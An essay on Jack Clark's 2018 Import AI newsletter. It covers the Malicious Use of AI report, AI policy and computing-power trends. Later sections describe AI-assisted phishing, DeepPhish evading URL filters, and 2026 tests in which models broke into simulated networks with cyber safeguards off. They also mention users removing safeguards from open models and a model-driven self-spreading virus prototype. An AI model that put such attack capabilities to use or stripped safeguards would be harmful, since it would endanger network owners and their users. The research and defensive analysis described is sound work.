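# Import AI, January to June 2018: Jack Clark's newsletter on AI misuse, computing power and company pledges

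## The newsletter and its author in early 2018

Import AI is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI) research, written by Jack Clark, a former technology reporter. In the first half of 2018, Clark sent out issues #76 to #100 while he was strategy and communications director at OpenAI, then a non-profit research company. ChatGPT was still more than four years away, and most of the research Clark summarised concerned narrow tasks, such as labelling photographs, playing old video games or getting a robot arm to stack blocks.

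There were also some early public arguments in those months about what AI companies owe everyone else. Clark and his co-authors published a report on malicious uses of AI. OpenAI issued a charter with promises about its own conduct, and Google staff protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that uses machine learning (software that learns from examples) to analyse drone footage. Clark's coverage of these events ranged from lengthy discussion to barely a mention.

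### From technology reporter to OpenAI

Clark came to AI from journalism. According to a Chinese-language profile, 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), he was born in Brighton, England, and received a degree in English literature and creative writing from the University of East Anglia in 2009. He then covered data centres, supercomputers and distributed systems (software that runs across many machines at once) for The Register, a British technology news site. In 2014 he moved to Bloomberg and began to write about AI. His editor there, Alistair Barr, later recalled that Clark kept asking to write about the subject in 2015, when few people paid attention to it. Clark has since described himself as "the world's only neural network reporter" of that time. Neural networks are the layered, trainable programs behind most modern AI.

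On 2 August 2016 Clark told a colleague that he had left Bloomberg and planned to study AI for a few months and then find work related to it. He joined OpenAI the same year. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) attributed the move to an obsession with AI that had grown out of his data-centre reporting.

By the spring of 2018 Clark had several other roles. According to a short biography that the U.S. House of Representatives posted for a hearing in April, he sat on an AI task force at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and helped run the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in the field. The biography also puts the readership of Import AI at "more than ten thousand experts around the world". Witnesses usually supply such biographies themselves, and this one gives no basis for the count or for calling the readers experts. The number is at least consistent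 with the 70,000 a week that Clark gave in *About*, a later page on the newsletter's website. In *Import AI #99*, Clark linked to a recording of the hearing and told readers that he had testified "on behalf of OpenAI and the AI Index".

The newsletter was not an OpenAI publication, and Clark seems to have written it in his spare time. In *Import AI* #85, he apologised for a short issue because he had been travelling and had "chosen sleep above reading papers". In #97, he advertised for an editor to work one and a half to two hours a week, typically at about nine on Sunday evenings, for about $25 an hour. The text of the advertisement describes the job as editing the OpenAI blog, but the heading and the subject line for applications call it an Import AI job. The mention of the blog may be a slip, since Sunday night is a more natural time to finish a weekly newsletter than to edit a company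 blog. If it was not, work on the newsletter and the blog overlapped more than the newsletter's personal tone suggests.

### How an issue was built

An issue usually held five to ten items, most of which followed a template. In *Import AI* #92, Clark used it for a paper by six researchers who had generated new levels for the video game Super Mario. The item opens with a joke headline ("Super MaGANo Brothers") and a one-line subtitle, then summarises the method. The researchers began with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces imitations and the other is trained to distinguish them from real examples. Their GAN learned to write levels as strings of numbers, each standing for a tile such as blue sky, an enemy or a piece of green pipe. They then used a method that imitates evolution to search for GAN inputs that produced levels with the properties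 a designer wanted.

Under "Results", Clark reported that the researchers had checked the levels against set criteria and tested whether a player could finish them. He also noted that the GAN sometimes drew pipes with sections missing. He gave his own opinion under "Why it matters", where he expected entertainment to adopt such methods early and imagined companies selling "infinite games" that adapt to each person's way of playing. The item ended with a "Read more" link to the paper.

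The template helps readers tell Clark's views from the researchers', because he mostly paraphrased the researchers until he reached "Why it matters". In #99, however, he interrupted a summary to say that he was "a little skeptical" of the comparison on which a paper's results rested, because the researchers had measured their system against an old rival. Many items had no "Why it matters" paragraph.

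About half of the issues then had a section called "OpenAI Bits & Pieces", with news of his employer's new papers, software and training programmes, or of his own talks. Every issue ended with "Tech Tales", a very short science-fiction story with a list of its inspirations. In #92 the narrator is a machine that must buy its memories from humans, who keep raising the price while its wages stay flat. Clark's story in #76 is about a man haggling with a robot shopkeeper over a copy of his dying cat's mind. The story in #99 was a guest piece by James Vincent about an actor whom car companies pay to stage accidents for their self-driving software.

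### Reporting on an employer and its rivals

Clark was covering a field in which OpenAI competed. He opened #81 with IMPALA, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind that learned dozens of games at once, and over the following months he wrote long items on work from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu. In the same issues he referred to OpenAI as "we", telling readers of #84, "We've released a set of tools to help people conduct research on robots". The section label and the pronoun were the only regular disclosure, but Clark also declared an interest where a single item called for it. He noted that he was a co-author when he recommended the report on malicious uses in #83, and he mentioned that he was enrolled in a Harvard programme when he passed on its job advertisement in #80.

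Clark did not give OpenAI's work extra space. In #99 he gave two sentences to *Improving Language Understanding with Unsupervised Learning*, the OpenAI work that began the GPT series and so led to ChatGPT, and several paragraphs to a study comparing a neural network with the brains of macaque monkeys.

The conflict of interest shows in Clark's tone. He often looked for the motives and weaknesses of other laboratories. In #84 he guessed that the Chinese company Alibaba had published its advertising methods because it thought it was behind Google and wanted to attract researchers. In #94 he reported at length the complaints about Duplex, a Google system that telephones shops and restaurants to make bookings. The critics thought it ethically dubious for a rich company's machine to call poorly paid workers without saying that it was a machine. He could also be generous, and in #76 he called Facebook's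 release of a trained speech-recognition model a "dividend" for other researchers. But in his OpenAI notices from these months, he neither questioned the work nor guessed why the company had released it.

The same caution applies to his writing about governments, because AI policy was part of his paid work and OpenAI had a stake in how governments would treat AI.

### Did the policy coverage grow?

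The June issues look more political than the January ones. Counting the items in one issue a month gives a rough test of that impression. The count below leaves out job advertisements, administrative notes, OpenAI notices and the closing story. Each item with its own headline counts once, and a follow-up marked "Related" counts as part of the item above it. A policy item is mainly about what a government, public body or company does or should do about AI through law, strategy, public spending or declared principles. A research item is mainly about a paper, dataset, piece of software or technical essay. "Other" covers products, business news, economics, forecasts and opinion about the field.

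| Issue | Month (2018) | Policy | Research | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #76 | January | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| #81 | February | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| #85 | March | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| #89 | April | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| #94 | May | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| #98 | June | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

Only four of the 38 items are about policy, and their number does not rise steadily. The four are an op-ed on technologists in government (#76), a history of Chinese technology policy (#89), and Google's AI principles and India's national strategy (both #98).

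A looser rule would also include some borderline items: an essay on military supply drones (#76), a podcast on automation and jobs (#85), a Chinese face-recognition company together with the fining of jaywalkers (#89), the anger over Duplex (#94) and a drone that watches crowds for violence (#98). The monthly counts would then be 2, 0, 1, 2, 1 and 3, still uneven and still highest in June.

A sample of six also misses the weeks with the most policy items. Issue #88 had two items on France's AI strategy, #95 had two on Washington, #96 had a separate policy section with four, and #99 had three. Most likely, until mid-May policy items came in bursts when governments or legislators published something, and from #95 they became a regular part of the newsletter. A second writer accounts for only some of that change, since Clark wrote the policy items in #95 and #99 himself.

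### Technologists in government and national strategies

In the January item, Clark discussed a New York Magazine op-ed by the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argued that nearly all the big policy debates of the century would have a technological component and that governments needed people who understood it. Schneier proposed a new US agency, a "Department of Technology Policy". Clark compared this with Ryan Calo's earlier proposal for a federal robotics commission and complained that Schneier had not explained how the department would differ from the White House's existing science and technology office, which was thinly staffed and had produced little on AI. Clark shared Schneier's concern but doubted that the agency would be created. In what he labelled a "somewhat gloomy policy comment", he wrote that it would be far easier to adapt existing laws and bodies to AI than to create an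 agency at a time of suspicion towards public spending on science.

From late March, national AI strategies appeared in quick succession. In #88 Clark summarised the French plan by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and politician, which called for large public datasets, a supercomputer for AI researchers and a national ethics committee. In #91 he covered a declaration in which 25 European countries promised to "join forces" on AI. He described it as a good-faith promise to coordinate, and took it seriously because he thought no European country could match China or the United States alone. Both have very large populations that share a language, and both can pay for big national research programmes. Unless European countries band together, he argued, they will end up with little influence and no major AI companies, just as they had ended up without major cloud computing companies.

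His item on the House of Lords, in #92, contains almost no opinion. A select committee of Britain's upper house had published a report of nearly two hundred pages, and Clark listed its main recommendations. The committee wanted the government to replace European research money lost through Brexit, keep funding several lines of research in case progress in deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) stalled, make it easier for small AI companies to sell to the state, and hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 on a common ethical framework. Clark also printed the committee's five proposed principles, the last of which was that AI should never be given the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people.

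In #95 Clark reported that the White House would set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, mostly of senior federal research officials, to advise it and to coordinate the government's AI research. Michael Kratsios, the deputy chief technology officer, had promised a light touch, saying the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts". Clark thought it remained to be seen whether leaving most AI development to private companies was the best choice when France and China were spending public money. He also said the plan did not address the problem of industry hiring away many of the most creative professors just as student numbers were booming.

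In both the European and the American items, Clark judged a strategy mainly by whether the country or bloc would keep up, and showed less interest in what a law might forbid. That outlook is natural for someone at a research company, though the politicians he quoted mostly shared it.

### Matthew van der Merwe's section

Matthew van der Merwe, a reader who had offered to write about policy, became the newsletter's second named writer in #96. Clark introduced the new policy section with the words "All credit to Matthew, all blame to me" and said he edited it lightly. The section had four items in #96, three in #97 and one in #98, and was missing from #99.

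The opinions in it are van der Merwe's unless Clark signed them. In #96 van der Merwe considered a proposal by Australia's chief scientist, Alan Finkel, for a "Turing Stamp" that would certify AI products much as Fair Trade labels certify food. He liked the idea that companies might compete on ethics without top-down regulation, but doubted that regulators could draw a clear line between "AI" and "computer". He also reported a Brookings Institution survey of about 1,500 American adults, of whom 42% supported government regulation of AI and 17% opposed it, and asked for more regular polling. A third item looked back at the Alvey Programme, a British push into AI that began in 1983. The programme built a research community but not the commercial products the government had hoped for, because companies were often unwilling or unable to invest.

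Clark openly interrupted van der Merwe's text once, in #97. Van der Merwe had written that large technology companies would help set standards for military AI. In a bracketed aside signed "Jack", Clark wondered how much of a role Google could still play in the United States, now that the Defense Department would regard it as "deeply partisan". Van der Merwe also called AI a "dual-use" technology, meaning one with both helpful and harmful uses. Clark left the term in, although he had argued in #83 that it was too weak for AI, so his editing seems to have been light.

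Van der Merwe's item on India in #98 summarises the government's discussion paper without offering a verdict. The paper identified five sectors where AI could do the most good with state help: healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport. The obstacles it named included a lack of research expertise, poor access to data and weak privacy rules. It proposed academic research centres, as well as bodies that would turn research into working systems with private partners.

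Clark later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, where he is now head of public benefit. He still writes the newsletter, which had reached *Import AI 482* by late 2026. It has more than 100,000 readers a week, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a page from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. In October 2026 Clark told readers that he was both "a narrator of what is happening in AI" and one of the people making it happen.

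## Omni-use technology and the Malicious Use of AI report

In issue #83, Clark recommended *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report of about a hundred pages that he and others had spent the previous year writing. The report describes how people could use AI to do deliberate harm and what researchers and governments might do about it. The project grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. Clark is third in the author list, which is in order of contribution.

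*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covered only AI that already existed, at least as a laboratory demonstration, or seemed plausible within five years. It left out accidents, mass unemployment and the danger that rival developers would neglect safety. It sorted the remaining threats into three domains: digital security (attacks on computer systems), physical security (attacks on people and infrastructure, for instance with drones) and political security (surveillance, propaganda and faked evidence).

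### How AI changes an attack

Brundage and colleagues derived their forecasts from six properties of AI:

- It is dual-use, and can serve military as well as civilian ends.
- It is efficient and scalable: a trained system can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and more computing power or more copies will do more of it.
- It can exceed human ability.
- It lets people act anonymously and at a psychological distance from their victims.
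- It spreads quickly, since other researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks.
- It has weaknesses of its own. Attackers can plant bad examples in its training data, or design inputs that it will misread.

The Malicious Use of AI report predicted three changes. Existing threats would grow, because cheap, copyable software lets more people attack more often and makes it worthwhile to pursue victims who once took too much effort. New threats would appear, such as convincing imitations of a specific person's voice, or drone swarms too large for any human team to steer. Typical attacks would also become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

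Fraudulent email shows how this works. Ordinary phishing sends one generic message to huge numbers of people and makes money despite a tiny success rate. Spear phishing, in which the attacker researches one victim and writes a tailored message, succeeds more often but takes skilled labour. If software can do the research and the writing, attackers can send tailored messages to huge numbers of people. In one of the report's fictional scenarios, an AI system works out from a woman's online profile that she would open an advertisement for model trains. The brochure she downloads contains malware that steals her password for the robot guarding her workplace.

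In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, only of experiments by security researchers. In one experiment, the company ZeroFox automatically generated tweets tailored to each target's interests, and the tweets got a high rate of clicks.

The report's four recommendations were mild. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers and should not impede research unless the benefits justify it. Researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and should warn the relevant people when they foresee harm. The field should borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, especially red teaming, in which an organisation has experts attack its own systems to find flaws. More kinds of people should join the discussion. Carrier Management (2018), a trade publication for insurers, wrote that the report recommended regulating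 AI as a dual-use technology, but none of the four recommendations does so.

### Clark's argument for a new word

The *Malicious Use of AI* report used the established term "dual-use". In *Import AI #83*, Clark argued that this was too weak and called AI an "omni-use technology" instead. People have misused nearly every important technology, he wrote, including axes, electricity and laboratory benches. He considered AI more dangerous than most because it runs on generic hardware and is mostly open-source software, which anyone may copy and change. Its capabilities also grow through public advances in algorithms and computing power. He concluded that regulating AI to stop bad people doing bad things was "(mostly) a non-starter", and suggested new forms of governance, community norms and standards for sharing information as alternatives.

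Clark did not define "omni-use" in #83, and the argument depends on a premise he did not spell out until #99, that the same components serve both helpful and harmful purposes. In this sense, a technology is omni-use when it is so general that nobody can regulate its harmful uses separately from the rest.

"Omni-use" differs less from "dual-use" than Clark suggested. The Malicious Use of AI report had already called AI dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", which covers a very wide range of uses. The new term is most useful as a warning against laws under which officials list sensitive goods and license the buyers. That approach can work for a particular chemical or machine part, but it is hard to see what an entry for software that learns from examples would cover.

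Regulation could still work. Laws against fraud and hacking punish what a person does, whatever the tool, and Brundage and colleagues thought the main difficulty with such laws was enforcing them across borders. They also suggested studying whether governments could monitor the inputs to AI, including hardware. Clark's point about generic hardware was already doubtful for the most advanced systems. In #83 he quoted Yann LeCun of Facebook, who said that his university students had far fewer graphics processors than they got as interns at the company. If the most advanced systems need more hardware than a university can afford, governments could monitor that hardware.

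### Four cases from the newsletter

The voice-cloning item in #83 fits Clark's idea well. Researchers at Baidu, a Chinese search company, had trained a system to imitate a speaker from a few recordings. It could help a voice service cope with many accents, or let a criminal record someone through a hacked device and then make the voice say anything. Both uses need a convincing copy, which the system could not yet produce. Its best versions needed a hundred samples and still sounded, Clark wrote, like "a troll speaking from the bottom of a well". He expected more computing power to fix that.

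Deep Video Portraits, covered in #97, was a counterpart for faces to Baidu's work on voices. The system tracks an actor's head position, expression and eye movements and transfers them to footage of somebody else. Its inventors proposed using it to dub films, and demonstrated it by putting Barack Obama's expressions on Vladimir Putin's face. A law could at least regulate how people present such videos. In the same issue Clark listed a fake speech by Donald Trump about climate change, made by a Belgian political party that said it wanted to start a debate, not trick viewers. Requiring a label on such videos would separate satire from deception without restricting the software.

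The drone study in #98 is a poor fit for the omni-use label. Researchers in Cambridge and India had trained a system to spot strangling, punching, stabbing and other violence in crowds filmed from the air. It classified some violent acts with more than 90% accuracy, but the roughly 2,000 images showed volunteers overacting. Clark doubted that it would work on real violence and noted that governments could use such a system to repress people. But a drone over a crowd is visible and has an identifiable operator, and a legislature could forbid its use or require a warrant. Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, also fits the label poorly. In #96 van der Merwe reported that the American Civil Liberties Union had found police agencies in three states renting it, and lawmakers can control what public bodies buy.

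DeepPhish, in #99, is Clark's best example. Researchers at Cyxtera Technologies, a security company, wanted to know how criminals might get past the AI filters that catch fraudulent web addresses. They collected addresses that had worked in earlier frauds and trained a model to write new ones in the same style. The share that got past automated detection rose from 0.69% to 20.90%. These figures don't show how many people would have clicked. A model that has learned what fraudulent addresses look like can be used for attack or defense, and a defender has good reason to build the attacking version first.

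Clark complained that neither the video paper nor the drone paper discussed the work's effects on society. He called this "remarkable" in #97 and "a little sad" in #98, where he asked researchers to confront such questions in the paper itself rather than wait for public criticism. The complaint does not apply to DeepPhish, since misuse was its subject. Discussing risks in a paper would not stop anyone from copying a published method, but it might make the researchers think about those risks while they can still change what they release.

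### Funding research and publishing it

In April, two months before those complaints, Clark had covered a proposal that would have addressed them. The Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, wanted peer reviewers to make authors describe the likely harms of their work as well as its benefits. Peer reviewers are the researchers who judge papers and grant applications. Anyone proposing to automate a common task would have to discuss the people who do it for a living. Papers on generative models, which produce text, sound or images, would have to discuss the possible damage to privacy and democratic debate.

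Clark summarised that part in #90 without objecting. But he did object to the academy's proposal that reviewers should not fund a project if applicants could make no reasonable argument that it would do more good than harm. He called this an "acutely dangerous path", arguing that "forbidden" research of any kind probably creates more problems than it solves.

Yet in #83 he had written that releasing everything in the open was "somewhat acceptable today but probably unacceptable in the future". The two positions are compatible, because one is about doing research and the other is about releasing it. A laboratory can build a voice-cloning system, use it to develop a detector and keep the code private. Withholding work is also easier to reverse than refusing to fund it, since the laboratory can publish later. If AI is omni-use, a reviewer who has only a proposal will struggle to predict whether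 the work will do net harm.

That last point also counts against Clark. Whoever decides which results to withhold has to make much the same prediction with only somewhat more information, and Clark did not say in either issue who should decide. By #97 he seemed less sure that withholding could work at all. He wrote that controlling the spread of a technique like Deep Video Portraits would be extremely difficult, of "dubious practicality" and potentially harmful to science.

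His word "forbidden" also overstated the academy's proposal, which was about public money, so companies could still have paid for the work. The more likely harm was that risky projects would move into private laboratories, where public funders have no say.

### The case for openness, and the report's critics

Brundage and colleagues themselves gave many of the arguments for openness. Publication lets researchers build on one another's work and turns theory into useful products quickly. Restrictions can also weaken security. They noted that some critics of US computer-crime law say it makes systems less safe by putting researchers who look for flaws at legal risk. Secrecy is also an imperfect defence, because well-funded attackers can steal code through espionage.

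The Malicious Use of AI report argued that restrictions could still reduce the risk from less capable attackers. It listed arrangements to investigate: assessing the risks of some papers before publication, sharing sensitive results only among trusted organisations, and "central access", in which customers use a system over the internet without receiving the system itself. It did not call for secrecy across the field, and it warned companies not to use fear of misuse to justify secrecy that is really motivated by competition. That warning applied equally to OpenAI, which employed three of the 26 authors.

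Some press coverage was mildly sceptical. Vice observed that AI still struggled to tell a turtle from a gun. This is a fair reminder of the technology's limits but little comfort, because Brundage and colleagues counted such mistakes among the weaknesses that attackers would exploit.

A more serious objection is that the recommendations are vague. They ask people to collaborate, take responsibility and widen the discussion, but give nobody a specific duty. Miles Brundage, the lead author, partly conceded this when he told reporters that the group had "a lot more questions than answers". The co-authors acknowledged that they still disagreed. In their defence, they had set out to identify topics for further study, and with no documented attacks to learn from, detailed rules would have been guesswork.

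### GPT-2 and staged release

The first large test of these ideas came a year later, at OpenAI. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage of text, and published only a small version. It said that people might use the full model to produce misleading news, spam or impersonations. It then released larger versions in stages, and the full model in November. Clark co-wrote the company's paper on the experiment, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, according to a profile of him on the website Prometheus Root.

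Staged release was a compromise between openness and secrecy, close to what Brundage and colleagues had meant when they asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication. The delay gave outsiders time to study the smaller models. Nobody can know whether it prevented any harm, because nobody can observe the misuse that an immediate release would have caused. Such a delay can also be short, as other researchers published a copy of similar size before OpenAI released the original.

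In 2020, OpenAI moved to central access with GPT-3, selling use of the model without publishing it. This made misuse easier to detect and stop, and it also protected a product. Outsiders could not easily tell which purpose mattered more to the company, the difficulty Brundage and colleagues had warned about.

### The forecasts in 2026

Of the three changes that Brundage and colleagues predicted, the growth of existing threats has the clearest support in the digital domain. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that on 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. They used software that security experts had written for red teaming, a practice the 2018 report had recommended, and combined it with cheap open models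 or with access bought from illegal resellers.

There is less sign of new kinds of attack. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quoted the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying the risk had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Horne blamed old flaws that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale.

The rise also came later than many experts had expected. Brundage and colleagues cited a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents thought attackers would use AI within twelve months. As late as September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing record numbers of fixes but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Some earlier uses of AI may have gone unnoticed, since a victim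 often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote a message.

Brundage and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. They expected defences to do best where the solution was obvious and someone had an incentive to pay for it, and they worried about small firms, poorer states and individuals. The position now is roughly what they expected. Horne said big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, while the NCSC aimed its November warning at organisations that still neglect the basics.

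AI models' hacking skills have improved very quickly. Brundage and colleagues noted that in 2016 the winner of a US government contest for automated hacking programs did badly against human experts. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder test, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The test network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and both models broke into it in every completed run. The faster of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, based on figures in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*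 (2026). However, the network had no security team on watch, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

These results support the central claim in Clark's omni-use argument. The institute has found that hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Developers who make a model better at programming will therefore tend to make it better at hacking too.

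But the institute ran the December tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. In public use, OpenAI keeps them on to try to separate harmful requests from the rest, which Clark thought mostly impossible. It can try this because the model stays on computers it controls. Clark had assumed that AI would remain open software. His pessimism looks better founded for open models, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking skill by six to ten months. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, though the institute did not know whether open models would match the latest jumps.

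Later in 2026, Clark wrote in *Import AI 467* about a prototype virus built by researchers in Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere. It uses a freely available model to break into machines, then runs the model on their graphics processors to work out how to infect more computers.

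## Measuring AI progress and counting computing power

Clark told a House of Representatives subcommittee on 18 April 2018 that if governments cannot regulate AI's harmful uses separately from the rest, they at least need to know what the technology can do and how fast it is changing. In #91 he wrote that better measurement and forecasting would help lawmakers make good policy and "protect against ignorant regulation". He also reported that one member of Congress had played a clip of HAL 9000, the disobedient computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to illustrate how hard AI systems are to interpret.

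### Clark's case to Congress

Clark argued in the *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) that AI's capabilities determine both its dangers and its benefits, so the pace of progress shapes the conditions that policy must address. His main example was image recognition. In 2012 a neural network correctly identified the objects in a standard set of photographs about 85% of the time. Five years later the figure was about 98%, better than people who tried the same test. An official who had last looked at the field in 2012 would have badly underestimated what AI could do by then.

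Outside such laboratory tests, Clark thought many of the basic figures were missing. Self-driving car companies kept their performance data secret, and robotics researchers had no standard environments for comparing their machines. There was little information about where governments and companies were already using AI, and little coordinated testing of whether it was ready for areas such as healthcare. Forecasts disagreed even on whether AI would add or remove jobs overall. For 2020, the World Economic Forum expected a net loss of about five million jobs, while the research firm Gartner expected a net gain of half a million.

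Clark wanted the government to pay for long-term measurement of AI and perhaps to have one agency lead the work. He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already developed some technical standards for the field. NIST took on part of this work in late 2023, when the government set up an AI Safety Institute there to test advanced models. Clark also asked for more public contests, and wondered whether Congress should revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced more than 700 reports between 1972 and 1995.

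OpenAI had an obvious interest in how well regulators understood its work, but Clark told lawmakers that they would get the most accurate view by learning about the subject themselves. He did not ask them to trust the industry's figures. A weakness of his argument is that measurement settles only some questions. Legislators who know how accurate face recognition is still have to decide whether the police should use it.

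Stanford's AI Index was already doing some of this measuring without the government. In his testimony, Clark cited its finding that US job advertisements for AI skills on the website Indeed had risen 4.5-fold since 2013. Jason Furman and Robert Seamans, two economists whose report Clark covered in #99, used the index to show that academic papers on AI had increased ninefold since 1996. In #109, later that summer, Clark advertised for a manager for the project and said he sat on its steering committee and gave it a few hours a week.

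Counts of papers and job advertisements measure interest in AI better than its abilities. Test scores measure abilities more directly but are easy to misuse. In #99 Clark described a review of BLEU, an automatic score for machine translation, by a researcher at the University of Aberdeen. The researcher examined 284 comparisons between BLEU and human judgement and concluded that the score was useful for assessing translation systems, but not individual texts or other kinds of language software.

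Computing power was not on Clark's list of missing figures. Two of his colleagues supplied it a month later.

### How "AI and Compute" arrived at its figures

On 16 May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They named better algorithms, more data and more computing power as the three drivers of AI progress. The first two are hard to quantify, so they measured the third by counting training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a single model. They thought this was a better guide to the power of the best models than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre.

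Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations in all. Where they had enough information, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations directly. For AlexNet, the 2012 network behind Clark's 85% figure, the calculation goes like this:

0.75 billion add-multiplies per image × 2 operations in each × 3 × 1.2 million images × 90 rounds of training ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

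The factor of three covers processing each image and then working backwards to correct the network's errors, which takes about twice as much calculation as the processing. The total is a little over 0.005 petaflop/s-days.

When a paper gave too little detail for this, Amodei and Hernandez multiplied the number of chips by their top speed and the days of training, then assumed that the chips had achieved only part of that speed, usually a third. They used both methods where they could, and the results were usually close:

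| System | What it does | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chips and time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Recognises images | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translates text | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Recognises images | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Transcribes speech | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Designs neural networks | 22 | 31 |

They chose about fifteen fairly well-known systems that had used a lot of computing power for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. The one that used the most computing power was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Ryan Carey (2018) gave its training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, more than 300,000 times AlexNet's.

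A 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings. At 3.4 months each, those take about 62 months, roughly the time between AlexNet's success in autumn 2012 and the publication of AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. That rate is equivalent to about 11.5-fold growth a year, which OpenAI rounded to ten.

OpenAI later corrected two of its numbers, which did not change the main finding. It had first given the doubling time as 3.5 months, the figure that Carey quoted in July. It had also compared the trend with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. It first took that rate to be once every 18 months and said computing power would have grown only 12-fold over the period at that pace. The corrected version uses a doubling time of two years for Moore's law and a 7-fold rise. Over exactly 62 months the two rates give about 11-fold and 6-fold, so OpenAI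 probably counted a slightly longer period.

According to OpenAI, the rise came partly from faster chips but mostly from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the selected systems trained on one to eight graphics processors (GPUs), chips originally made for video games. From 2014 to 2016, the largest used 10 to 100 GPUs, but adding more brought little benefit until researchers found better ways to divide the work.

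In #90, Clark described a Google experiment in which the usual method of splitting a language model's training across GPUs brought diminishing returns after about 128 GPUs and did worse with 256. The researchers overcame this limit by training several copies of the model at once and having each learn from the others' predictions.

Amodei and Hernandez thought the growth could continue for several more years. The largest training runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. They concluded that people should start addressing safety and malicious use immediately, before the growth in computing power produced much more capable systems.

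### What the newsletter printed

*Import AI* did not mention "AI and Compute" in issues #90 to #103, which ran from April to July. The first two issues after "AI and Compute" came out, #95 and #96, had no section of OpenAI news. When the section returned in #97, Clark used it to advertise a training programme. The omission is strange for someone who had just asked Congress for better measurements of AI, and Clark did not explain it.

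The same concern does appear in other items, such as LeCun's remark in #83 about university students not having enough GPUs. In #89 Clark discussed an essay by the AI researcher Bharath Ramsundar, who expected AI programs to speed up faster than ordinary software even though conventional processors had almost stopped improving. Neural networks consist largely of simple calculations that many chips can do at once. Clark thought Ramsundar might be right and attributed much of the recent progress in AI to better processors.

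In #89, Clark also reported that SenseTime, the Chinese face-recognition company, had raised $600 million and planned to build at least five supercomputers within a year. He labelled the item "Strategic compute". By then he was treating computing power, like national AI strategies, as a matter of competition between companies and countries.

### "Big Empiricism" and the poorer laboratories

Clark made his clearest statement in #96, in an item about a large Google experiment on image recognition. Researchers often take a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and adapt it to a new task. The Google team tested whether networks with higher ImageNet scores were also better for this purpose, using 13 networks on 12 tasks in three ways, or 468 combinations in all. A high score was at best a weak guide to a network's performance on a new task without further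 training, and a better guide once the team had trained the network on that task.

Clark called this kind of work "Big Empiricism". Researchers take a known technique and run it on an unprecedented scale, or test a popular idea through many expensive variations. He thought it supported the view that AI science was splitting in two, with many organisations doing basic research and a few, mostly rich ones, studying questions that need very large computers.

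OpenAI's figures support him. One of his examples of Big Empiricism was the original paper on Neural Architecture Search, in which Google researchers had software design neural networks by trying out thousands of them. By OpenAI's estimate, this took 800 GPUs and 28 days, so few university departments could have repeated it.

But other items in the newsletter suggest that poorer groups could catch up once others had paid for the first result. In #100 Clark noted that new methods were making architecture search affordable for researchers with fewer resources. In #92 he had praised Fast.ai, a small research group, for its results in a Stanford contest to train an image-recognition system cheaply. Fast.ai spent $72.53 on rented computing, compared with $49.30 for Google on its own specialised chips. The difference was small, but the contest used a familiar problem with a known target, and a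 group exploring a new question would also have to pay for its failed attempts.

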